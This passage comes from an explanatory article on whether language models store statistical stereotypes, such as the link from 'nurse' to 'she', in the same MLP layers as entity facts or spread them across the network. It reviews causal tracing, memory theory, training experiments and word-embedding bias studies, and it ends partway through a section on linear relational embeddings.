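# How language models store statistical stereotypes: like facts about entities, or distributed across the network

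## Facts, stereotypes and what it means to store them in one place

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Whatever it can reproduce about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have spent years trying to find out where in the weights this information is. Most of them have looked for facts about named people and places. A smaller group has looked for social stereotypes, and they disagree on whether a model stores these in the same place as its facts or spreads them through the whole network. The answer matters to engineers who want to remove a stereotype without damaging what the model knows, because they have to decide which part of the model to change.

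Take three unfinished sentences, each of which needs a pronoun next:

- "Marie Curie won the prize because"
- "The king left the room because"
- "The nurse left the room because"

A model will probably continue the sentences about Marie Curie, the king and the nurse with "she", "he" and "she", but for different reasons. Marie Curie's gender is an entity fact, a discrete association between a named subject and one correct value. "King" has factual gender because maleness is part of the word's meaning. The nurse's sex is not given by the sentence or by the definition of "nurse", so a model that prefers "she" relies on a statistical stereotype. This is a graded association between a group, name or occupation and a trait, which the model holds as a probability rather than as a single right answer. The pronoun alone doesn't show which kind of association produced it.

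### Stereotypes as conditional probabilities

The philosopher Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, analyses a stereotype as a claim about the conditional probability P(F | G), the probability that someone in group G has feature F. Confusing this with P(G | F) is a fallacy, since P(woman | nurse) is high but P(nurse | woman) is low. Stegenga also distinguishes an absolute reading, on which more than half of the group has the feature, from a relative reading, on which the feature only has to be more common in the group than in some contrast group. "Nurses are women" is true on both readings, but "the Irish are red-headed" is true only on the relative one, since about 10% of Irish people have red hair, according to the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues in *Stereotypes* (2016).

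Their model of human judgement uses a likelihood ratio, P(t | G) / P(t | −G), where t is a type of person, G is the group being judged and −G is the comparison group. People recall the types with a high ratio first and give them too much weight. For example, only about 17% of Floridians are elderly, and the largest share are between 19 and 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of over-65s, so people tend to think of Floridians as elderly. Such a stereotype reflects a real difference between groups but exaggerates how common the type is.

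Three numbers should be distinguished when discussing a language model's stereotypes about, for example, nurses. The base rate in the world is the share of nurses who are women. The base rate in the training text is how often the text pairs nurses with female words, which can differ from the world because writers choose what to mention. The model's probability is the probability it gives to "she" after a prompt about a nurse. A model can match its training text closely and still misrepresent the world, or it can exaggerate a weak association in the text. Even an accurate probability causes errors about individuals. If nine in ten nurses were women and a model always picked the more likely pronoun, it would use the wrong pronoun for one nurse in ten.

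This also makes stereotypes harder to study. Experimenters can test facts by counting correct answers, but the nurse example has no correct answer, so they can only measure whether a probability rises or falls.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

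h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from the whole network. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the analogy of a bank of sliders. Each property a model can represent, such as "plays basketball", has a slider, and heads and MLPs move the sliders as the token passes through the layers.

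Attention heads are the only parts that carry information between positions. At a given token, a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, reads from those with high scores, and writes a transformed copy into the current residual stream. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself. It multiplies the incoming vector x by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Neuron by neuron, that comes to

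m = Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

so neuron j compares x with its own vector kⱼ and adds the vector vⱼ in proportion to the match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost exactly the formula of a key-value memory, in which an input pattern (the key) triggers an output (the value). The paper conjectured that each value stands for a distribution over the tokens that tend to follow the pattern, so the format has room for graded associations as well as single answers.

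### The standard account of fact recall

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" shows how these parts work together. Early attention heads combine information from the tokens of the name at the last subject token. Early and middle MLP layers respond to the combined name by adding what the model has learned about it, including its city. Meanwhile, information from the words "is in the city of" moves to the last token of the prompt and determines which attribute is needed. Later attention heads at that token then retrieve "Seattle" from the enriched vector at the last subject token.

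Much of the evidence goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used a method they named causal tracing. It runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run the model answers correctly and the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds heavy random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of what the sentence is about and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter puts a single saved state back, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" recovers, that state carried something the answer depends on. The amount of recovery is the state's indirect effect:

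IE = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of the network. The technique builds on earlier work on stereotypes. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used the same kind of mediation analysis to find neurons that contribute to biased guesses about gender.

Meng and colleagues averaged their maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They also restored a state in a low layer while freezing the MLP outputs above it at their corrupted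 values. This removed the restored state's effect, while freezing the attention outputs caused no comparable loss.

They concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that attention copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. (The same paper introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in one MLP layer; its successor MEMIT spreads edits over several.)

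A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information needed for the answer reaches the last token, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen positions across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in lower layers cut it by 35% to 45%, which means the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attribute does.

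They also found the 50 vocabulary words closest to the vector at the last subject token and measured what share were related to the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%. Switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

These results changed the 2022 account by showing that enrichment already happens in the lower layers and that attention heads store some pairings of subject and attribute as well as moving information. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the answer was the top word in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer. In 30.2% of these extraction events (39.3% in the larger GPT-J), at least one head held the pairing in its own weights. GPT-2 had such pairings in 150 different heads.

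### Patching, ablation and probing

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which means replacing an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measuring the change in output. An experimenter can replace the subject with a comparable one instead of adding noise. For example, they can replace "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" and check which restored state changes the output from "Rome" back to "Paris".

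In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) retested GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts and found that the peak in the MLP layers, near layer 16, was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur with ordinary text, though they do not call the noise results illusory. They also found that restoring several adjacent MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done, gives a sharper peak than restoring layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The qualitative finding is therefore fairly safe, but the site looks narrow partly because of the procedure.

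In ablation, the experimenter switches off a neuron, head, layer or connection, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the behaviour disappears, the network needed that part, but if it survives, the part may still normally contribute, because other parts can take over. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rate patching and ablation as the gold standard for locating a behaviour, although both require a separate run for nearly every part tested.

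Probing takes less compute. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal states. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) applied probes for nine attributes, such as age, race and religion, to 32 MLP layers and found that they tended to read stereotype associations better in the middle and deeper layers. Scores varied widely by attribute, averaging 0.85 across layers for physical appearance and 0.39 for race, out of a maximum of 1. A good score means that the information is present in a layer, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it there.

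### How the account stands in 2026

The account of factual recall from 2022 and 2023 is still the usual starting point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places factual recall primarily in MLP layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the account as canonical and lists refinements, including the finding that several mechanisms each contribute to the right answer.

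This account does not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 17 models. GPT and Llama models fitted the account, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs at the last subject token. Restoring early attention helped recall a lot, but putting its corrupted output back hardly hurt recall. The contribution showed again only when Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero.

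Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) pose a more basic challenge in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for a minimal set of layers that have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they passed the name through a path of a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with states from a different name. The answer was available on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but one layer was almost never enough. A typical path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and a third of the Llama paths and over three quarters of the Qwen paths skipped layers along the way.

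Hochman and colleagues also found another, deeper set of layers that could do the same job for roughly 80% of the facts. They concede that a model may never use these backups in normal operation, but they still call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

The finding that MLP layers at the last subject token play a large part in recalling facts has held up, at least outside the Qwen family, but the idea that each fact is stored in one layer has not. If facts need several layers and have backups, then finding a stereotype in several layers does not distinguish it from a fact. The evidence is also limited in scope, because most of these experiments use CounterFact, a dataset of short statements about named subjects with one right answer each. Meng and colleagues said they had not investigated other kinds of learned belief.

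### Four meanings of "distributed", and three of "where"

Researchers who call an association distributed can mean quite different things.

Storage may be spread over layers, like the paths that Hochman and colleagues found, or over component types, so that embeddings, attention heads and MLPs each hold a part. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, 2024) stripped models down to the connections needed for a given kind of knowledge. In GPT-2, they found the knowledge in the heads and MLPs of several layers. The important components were more concentrated in TinyLlama, a small model.

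An association may also be spread across the neurons within one layer. Networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property a direction across many neurons, which is called superposition. Meng and colleagues similarly treat a key in the MLP as a pattern over all the neurons of a layer, whereas the key-value paper of 2020 assigned one key to each neuron. An association may also be spread across token positions, with part of it computed at "nurse" and part at the last token of the prompt.

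A stereotype can be local in one of these senses and distributed in another. Suppose a model's association of "nurse" with "she" is stored in a single layer but spread across thousands of that layer's neurons. A researcher who edits whole weight matrices would correctly call it local, and one who looks for single neurons would correctly call it distributed.

The word "where" can also mean several things. Training stores an association in the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The model then represents the association in activations, which exist only while it processes a prompt, and some component uses it to change the output. In the nurse example, the association might be stored in the embedding weights and be readable from the residual stream in every later layer, while a single attention head near the end might use it to choose a pronoun. Probing and tracing examine activations, ablation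 tests whether a component uses the association, and weight editing changes the weights.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and located many of them outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually target, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to the usual layers worked anyway. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Where a stereotype appears in activations is therefore a poor guide to which weights to change.

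### Three positions on stereotypes

On the same-store view, a stereotype is an association the model learned from text, like any other, and the link from "nurse" to "she" is stored in the same place as the link from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", in MLP layers that act on the last subject token. The argument for this view is that training text doesn't label some regularities as facts and others as stereotypes. *Fairness Mediator* starts from the related assumption that MLP layers encode stereotype associations. Yao and colleagues apply the same procedure to capital cities and to pairings such as occupation and gender, or name and religion.

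On the spread-out view, a stereotype is the sum of many small leanings in embeddings, heads and MLPs across all layers of the network. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) used a contrast score to find the 200 attention features and 200 MLP features most closely tied to stereotypes in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Every layer had some of each. The attention features peaked at layer 0 with 30, and the MLP features at layer 4 with 33. An even spread would put about 17 of each type in each layer, so the peaks are real but modest. This kind of ranking only identifies candidates, and an intervention is needed to test whether the model depends on them.

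The other-sites view is that MLP layers store stereotypes as well as facts, but in different parts of the network. *BiasEdit* (2025) used a method like fact tracing on gender and race bias and found that MLPs mattered most in the lowest layers, with a peak at layer 5 in one model. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored the neurons of a Llama model with a measure called IG² and found most bias neurons near the output end, in layers 31 and 32. These results conflict with each other as much as with the account that places facts in the middle layers. Some of the conflict probably comes from the methods, since one paper traced a word that expresses the bias and the other scored neurons. The models also differ.

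One variant of this view needs no single storage site, because many layers might each add a little along one shared direction in the residual stream, such as a direction from male to female. The stereotype would then be spread across many weights but appear in the activations along a single direction. "Marie Curie", "king" and "nurse" would all shift the activations along that direction, but through different weights and by different amounts.

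## What theory and training experiments predict

A language model is trained to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Predicting "she" after a sentence about a nurse lowers this loss, and so does predicting "Seattle" after one about the Space Needle. A simple mathematical model of memory suggests one way a network could still store the two differently. One weight matrix can hold both kinds of association, but the gender leanings of many occupations can share a single direction in it, while unrelated facts mostly cannot. This difference changes what happens when an engineer erases or edits the associations.

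### One matrix can hold both

A linear associative memory is an MLP's key-value memory with the nonlinear function left out. A single weight matrix W then holds every key kᵢ, such as the one for "nurse", together with its value vᵢ:

W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

To read the memory, multiply it by a key:

W kⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ)

If the keys are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, every dot product in the sum is zero except kⱼ · kⱼ, which is 1. The output is therefore exactly vⱼ.

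A model turns its final vector into a score for every token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If "she" and "he" are the only candidates, the probability p of "she" depends only on the gap g between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), or equivalently g = ln(p / (1 − p))

To give "she" a 90% probability for "nurse", the model needs a logit gap of ln 9 = 2.20 between "she" and "he". For a fact it holds at 99%, such as Marie Curie's gender, the gap must be ln 99 = 4.60. The memory can store both, and only the size of the stored value differs.

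Ordinary training also pushes the values towards these sizes. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so if "she" follows "nurse" nine times in ten, a gap above 2.20 makes the predictions worse. That stereotypes are graded is therefore no reason to expect a network to store them somewhere else.

### Shared answers and unrelated answers

Let d be the output direction that raises "she" relative to "he", scaled so that one unit of d adds 1 to the gap. Now store 40 occupations, with a positive gap for "nurse", a negative one for "mechanic", and so on. Every value is a multiple of d, so d can be taken out of the sum:

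W = Σᵢ gᵢ d kᵢᵀ = d (Σᵢ gᵢ kᵢ)ᵀ = d wᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its output lies along one direction for every input. The vector w holds the leanings of all 40 occupations. If the memory instead stores 40 people with 40 unrelated birthplaces, the values point in 40 different directions, no shared direction can be factored out of the sum, and the rank is near 40.

However, the rank depends on the number of different answers, not on whether the association is a fact or a stereotype. The genders of 40 historical figures also give a matrix of rank one, along the same d, while stereotypes about hair colour, age and wealth need several directions. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) makes a similar point about linear readouts of relations. No name is chiefly "known for" its gender, but a readout of gender has only two possible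 answers. An experiment that compares occupational gender with birthplaces therefore varies both the number of answers and the type of association. A fairer experiment would compare the gender of "nurse" with the gender of Marie Curie.

The figure of 40 also assumes that the memory reproduces every value exactly. Real networks can be less exact, because the right city only has to score higher than the other cities. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) calculates how much this increases capacity. A space with n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal keys, so an orthogonal memory stores at most n associations. If the keys are random and overlap slightly, a linear memory can store close to n² associations, about as many as it has weights, and a matrix of rank m can store about m × n, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.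 So 40 birthplaces in a wide network might need a rank well below 40. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to transformers trained on a finite sample.

The saving applies only if different inputs have different answers. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can fall back to n if many inputs share an answer. This happens because two random keys overlap by roughly 1/√n, so reading one association picks up a little of all the others. With birthplaces, most of this interference points towards unrelated cities and hardly affects the right one, whereas with gender leanings all of it points along d. Since w has only n entries, a linear memory can set at most n leanings independently, and any others have to follow from features that occupations share.

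MLPs don't have this limit because they include a nonlinear step. When Nichani and colleagues trained one to sort its inputs into just 32 answers, the number of associations it could store still grew in proportion to its parameters. An MLP therefore has the capacity to store an occupation that goes against the pattern.

### Generalising, erasing and editing

A model can have a stereotype about an occupation that never appeared in training. For example, the occupation's key could be 0.6 k(nurse) + 0.8 k(new), where k(new) is at right angles to everything stored. This key has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The memory gives it a gap of 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.32, which is a 79% probability of "she".

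The same overlap is harmful for facts. If a new person's key overlapped a stored person's by 0.6, the memory would add 0.6 × 4.60 = 2.76 to the new person's logit for the stored person's birthplace. Against a single alternative, that gives 94% confidence in an answer that is probably wrong. Training should therefore tend to separate the keys of individuals more than those of "nurse" and "midwife".

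Removing the part of every output that lies along the direction d sets all 40 occupations, and the unseen one, to 50% at once. It also removes Marie Curie's gender and the factual gender of "king" if those use the same direction. Unrelated birthplaces have no single direction that an engineer could remove this way.

Editing one key, by contrast, affects other inputs according to their overlap with it. Setting "nurse" to 50% means subtracting 2.20 d k(nurse)ᵀ from W, which lowers any other input's leaning by 2.20 times its overlap. The unseen occupation loses its entire leaning of 1.32, an occupation with an overlap of 0.1 loses 0.22, and "mechanic", with no overlap, keeps its leaning. How far an edit generalises therefore depends on how much the keys overlap, which bears on why MEMIT edits fail to carry over to unseen occupations (discussed in the section on editing weights).

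### Facts that no rule predicts

So far we have assumed that the keys overlap. Whether real keys overlap usefully depends on similar inputs having similar answers, and for many facts they don't. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in the post series *Fact Finding* (2023), after trying to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how those layers perform it.

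They explain the failure by arguing that looking up facts is close to pure memorisation. They define a pure memorisation task as one in which earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Such a task has no "macrofeatures", which are properties that many inputs share and that help predict the answer. It has only "microfeatures", which pick out one example or a few. The intermediate states of a network that solves the task therefore have no meaning beyond a list of which inputs produce which outputs.

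Occupational stereotypes look like the opposite case. Being a caring profession is a macrofeature, and so is involving engines. In a footnote, the team describes a task in which each point's colour is random, with a probability set by its cluster. A perfect model would learn one calibrated probability per cluster, and a stereotype has the same form.

Real facts often fall between pure memorisation and general rules. The team calls these "memorisation with rules of thumb" and gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. Athletes' sports are another example, because a name can suggest an ethnicity, which can suggest a sport. Pythia did much better than the team thought such guesses could explain, but a model could still combine a stereotype with a memorised fact when answering a question. If so, an experiment that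 traces the answer would pick up both.

### Models learn base rates first

Training experiments show that models also learn base rates and individual facts at different times. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on invented biographies. The standard set-up had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. The attributes were random, so the model could not work out anything about one person from another.

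Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues used 20 for training and 5 for testing, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a training sentence. The name and the kind of attribute always came before the answer. The researchers compared the model's loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible using only how common each answer is, without information about any individual.

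The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned the overall distribution of answers and reached the baseline. Its performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. It began to learn who was born where only after that. The pattern held for models of up to 400 million parameters and for a recurrent network, an older design that passes information along the text without attention.

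During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needs for recall. Early in training, when predicting an answer, it attended mostly to the words that show which attribute comes next, and attention to the name rose later. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training and forced the model to use attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, which made the plateau disappear. Patterns taken from 500 or 1,000 steps into training, when the model was learning base rates, slowed learning compared with untrained patterns. In this setting, the model uses partly different routes to predict base rates and recall individual facts, since it needs only the attribute words for a base rate but also needs the name for a fact.

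Nichani and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for a simplified attention layer. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns the distribution of answers for each relation and ignores the subject. If asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country, which they describe as a form of hallucination. In a small experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and up to 8 answers per relation, the loss stayed for a while at ln 8 (about 2.08), the loss from guessing evenly among eight answers, and then fell to zero. The model learns about relations first because each relation appears in far more training examples than each subject does.

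A word like "nurse" occurs in sentences about many people, so it should behave more like a relation than a name, and models should learn its associations early. Evidence from real text fits this prediction. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of models, using pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the preference for the stereotyped sentence rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training. Overall scores changed little after that.

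Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the relevant words occur together in samples of the training text. At the start of training, these counts had no relation to the models' preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it grew during the same period as general language ability. They suggest that models acquire stereotypes simply by learning which words go together. They did not track entity facts in the same models, so their results show that stereotypes appear early but not that they appear before facts.

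Stable overall scores can also hide large variation in specific biases. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that the gender bias of every profession tested in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, kept fluctuating after the loss had levelled off. Earlier work cited in the paper found similar inconsistency in tests of factual knowledge, so instability does not distinguish stereotypes from facts either. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, overall scores on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

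Learning order alone says little about location. A network can learn a base rate first and later write individual facts into the same matrix.

### Where training puts common associations

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, looked directly at where associations are stored, using a task that mixes a fixed association with one the model has to work out from the text. In each training sequence, a trigger token was followed half the time by a token specific to that sequence and half the time by a generic token shared by all sequences. The model could learn the generic association once, but it had to find the specific token earlier in each sequence.

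In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a two-layer transformer learned the generic token first and gave it a probability of about 50%, which matched the data. When they removed the second-layer MLP, the model predicted the specific token with a probability of about 98%. The MLP had stored a graded association with the generic token, while attention produced the specific one.

The proposed explanation comes from the first step of training in a simplified model. With N possible specific tokens, the training signal for the generic association is about N times weaker in the attention weights than in the feed-forward weights, if both have the same learning rate. The feed-forward weights can therefore learn the association from a few examples, while the attention weights need more examples as N grows.

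In a linear memory without any MLP, both associations ended up in one matrix but in separate parts of it. The generic one took up a single direction and the N specific ones took up the other N − 1. This is the rank argument again, except that here training produced the separation. (The formal proof covers only N = 2.)

Chen and colleagues found a similar split in Pythia 1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. When they replaced one of its MLP matrices with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the matrix's largest components, the probability of "the" fell to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.30. The model had learned to predict "the" within about ten training steps, long before it learned to predict "Spain".

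A similar separation between shared and individual information appears in the MLPs of a larger model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over a lot of text, curvature is higher for directions that many inputs use than for directions that matter for only a few, because most of the text does not depend on the latter.

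Merullo and colleagues then removed the low-curvature components from three layers. Afterwards, the model could reproduce only 3% to 16% of the passages it had memorised word for word. It kept 74% to 86% of its accuracy on questions that depend on remembered facts, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

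If stereotypes rely on shared directions, they should survive this edit better than rare facts do. Merullo and colleagues did not test stereotypes, but performance held up well on a benchmark of common-sense questions, perhaps the closest thing they measured. Their result also shows that a layer can be too coarse a unit for this dispute, because a single matrix can contain both widely shared and narrowly used information that is partly separable.

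The two interventions had opposite effects on facts, though. Keeping only the largest components helped Pythia produce the answer "Spain", while keeping only the high-curvature components caused OLMo to lose facts about chief executives. The interventions rank the parts of a matrix by different measures, so a stereotype that many inputs share may not be among the largest components.

### What this means for the three positions

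The same-store view has good mathematical support, since one matrix can hold both kinds of association. Chen and colleagues' results also support it, because the graded association ended up in the MLP.

There is also an argument that stereotypes are spread across layers. A gap of 2.20 can come from one layer or from twelve layers that each add about 0.18 along d. Early in training, every layer with access to "nurse" gets roughly the same signal to move its output towards d, and a single direction uses little of a layer's capacity, so many layers could learn the same leaning at once. But facts can be distributed too. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in its attention weights or in its MLP, and in their experiments different mixtures of the two worked about equally well.

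The most plausible reason to expect other storage sites is that "nurse" is usually a single token and most full names are not. A model has to combine the tokens of a full name before it can retrieve facts about the person, but the gender association of "nurse" could be stored in the word's own embedding, with no lookup. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) found something close to this when they tracked how an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, represented gender during training on English Wikipedia. Information about gender became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, and debiasing those embeddings reduced bias in a later task. This result may not carry over to transformers, because an LSTM lacks the MLP layers where a transformer could store the information instead.

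None of these experiments settles what large models do. The proofs cover networks with one or two layers, usually with fixed embeddings and artificial data. The synthetic datasets also lack a real counterpart to a stereotype. The people in Zucchet and colleagues' biographies aren't divided into groups with different base rates. Chen and colleagues included a graded association, but it depends only on the last token, like "the" after "in", whereas the link from "nurse" to "she" has to cross several words. For a closer test, researchers could train a model on biographies in which most nurses are women but some named nurses are men, then look for both kinds of association in the weights.

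## Evidence from word embeddings and linear readouts

If a model's embedding of "nurse" is already closer to "she" than to "he", part of the stereotype is in place before any attention head or MLP layer acts. Researchers found associations like this in word vectors before the first transformers appeared. More recent studies have tried to read associations out of transformers with simple formulas, layer by layer. Stereotypes are easy to read within the first few layers, but so are many facts. Showing that a model uses what a formula can read is much harder.

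### Gender in word vectors

Older language tools such as word2vec give every word one fixed vector. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together, and these vectors are the whole model. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) measured associations by comparing distances between vectors, for example whether female names lie closer to family words and male names to career words. The paper reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. It also found that the gender association of an occupation word correlates with the share of workers in that occupation who are women.

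*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) tested the same relationship on 62 occupations in the United Kingdom and found a correlation of 0.57, so the vectors track real-world base rates only loosely. Part of the remaining variation seems to reflect stereotype in the everyday sense. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) put workforce shares and crowd workers' ratings of how "male" or "female" each job seems into a single regression, and the vectors followed the ratings more closely than the shares.

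Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that a single direction captures much of this. In its simplest form, the gender leaning of a word w is

leaning(w) = w · (he − she)

where each word stands for its vector. A positive number means the word leans male and a negative one that it leans female. In vectors trained on Google News, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" leaned furthest towards "she", while "maestro" and "skipper" leaned furthest towards "he".

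These leanings reflect all the contexts in which a word occurs, not just how often it is paired with a gendered word. The vector for "nurse" leans female, even though "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues point out this difference in frequency, which arises because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid.

They also found that a linear boundary can separate words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from words that only suggest a gender, such as "receptionist". This let them remove the gender direction from "receptionist" and keep it in "queen", an early version of what engineers now call concept erasure.

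### What remains after removing the direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much this removal achieves. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort their vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before the removal and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on the leanings of 1,000 words predicted those of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before the removal and 88.9% after it.

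The reason is that "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" even when it is equally far from "he" and "she". In the linear memory discussed above, erasing the output direction d doesn't change the overlap between the keys, so a later component could recover the gender leaning from that overlap. These two tests used only strongly biased words, but Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern across a full list of professions. After the removal, a profession's original leaning still correlated at 0.61 with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours, down from 0.75. A single direction therefore doesn't capture all of a stereotype in word vectors.

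### When word vectors feed a deep network

Word2vec represents the association between two words by how close their vectors are. In a transformer, the embedding is only the starting value of the residual stream, and later layers can strengthen, weaken or ignore what it carries. The word2vec results show that text contains stereotypes that one vector per word can capture, but not that GPT or Llama models store them in their embeddings.

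*Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) tracked bias towards female-associated or male-associated names and terms through the layers of several models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. The direction of the bias was fairly consistent across the layers of each model, but in some cases it reversed in the first and last layers. The raw embedding is therefore an unreliable guide to what the rest of the network represents.

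### A linear formula for whole relations

The most direct comparison of stereotypes and facts at this level comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to know how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let s be the residual stream at the last subject token after some layer, and let o be the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model does in between is a function F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. F includes all the remaining attention heads and MLP layers, so it is highly non-linear. The question is whether one matrix and one constant vector can stand in for it across a whole relation, such as musicians and their instruments:

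LRE(s) = W s + b

Unlike a probe, a linear relational embedding (LRE) needs no training, because Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model's derivatives. The Jacobian ∂F/∂s lists how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average Jacobian over eight example subjects, and b is the average of F(s, c) − W s. This W underestimates how strongly the output responds, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

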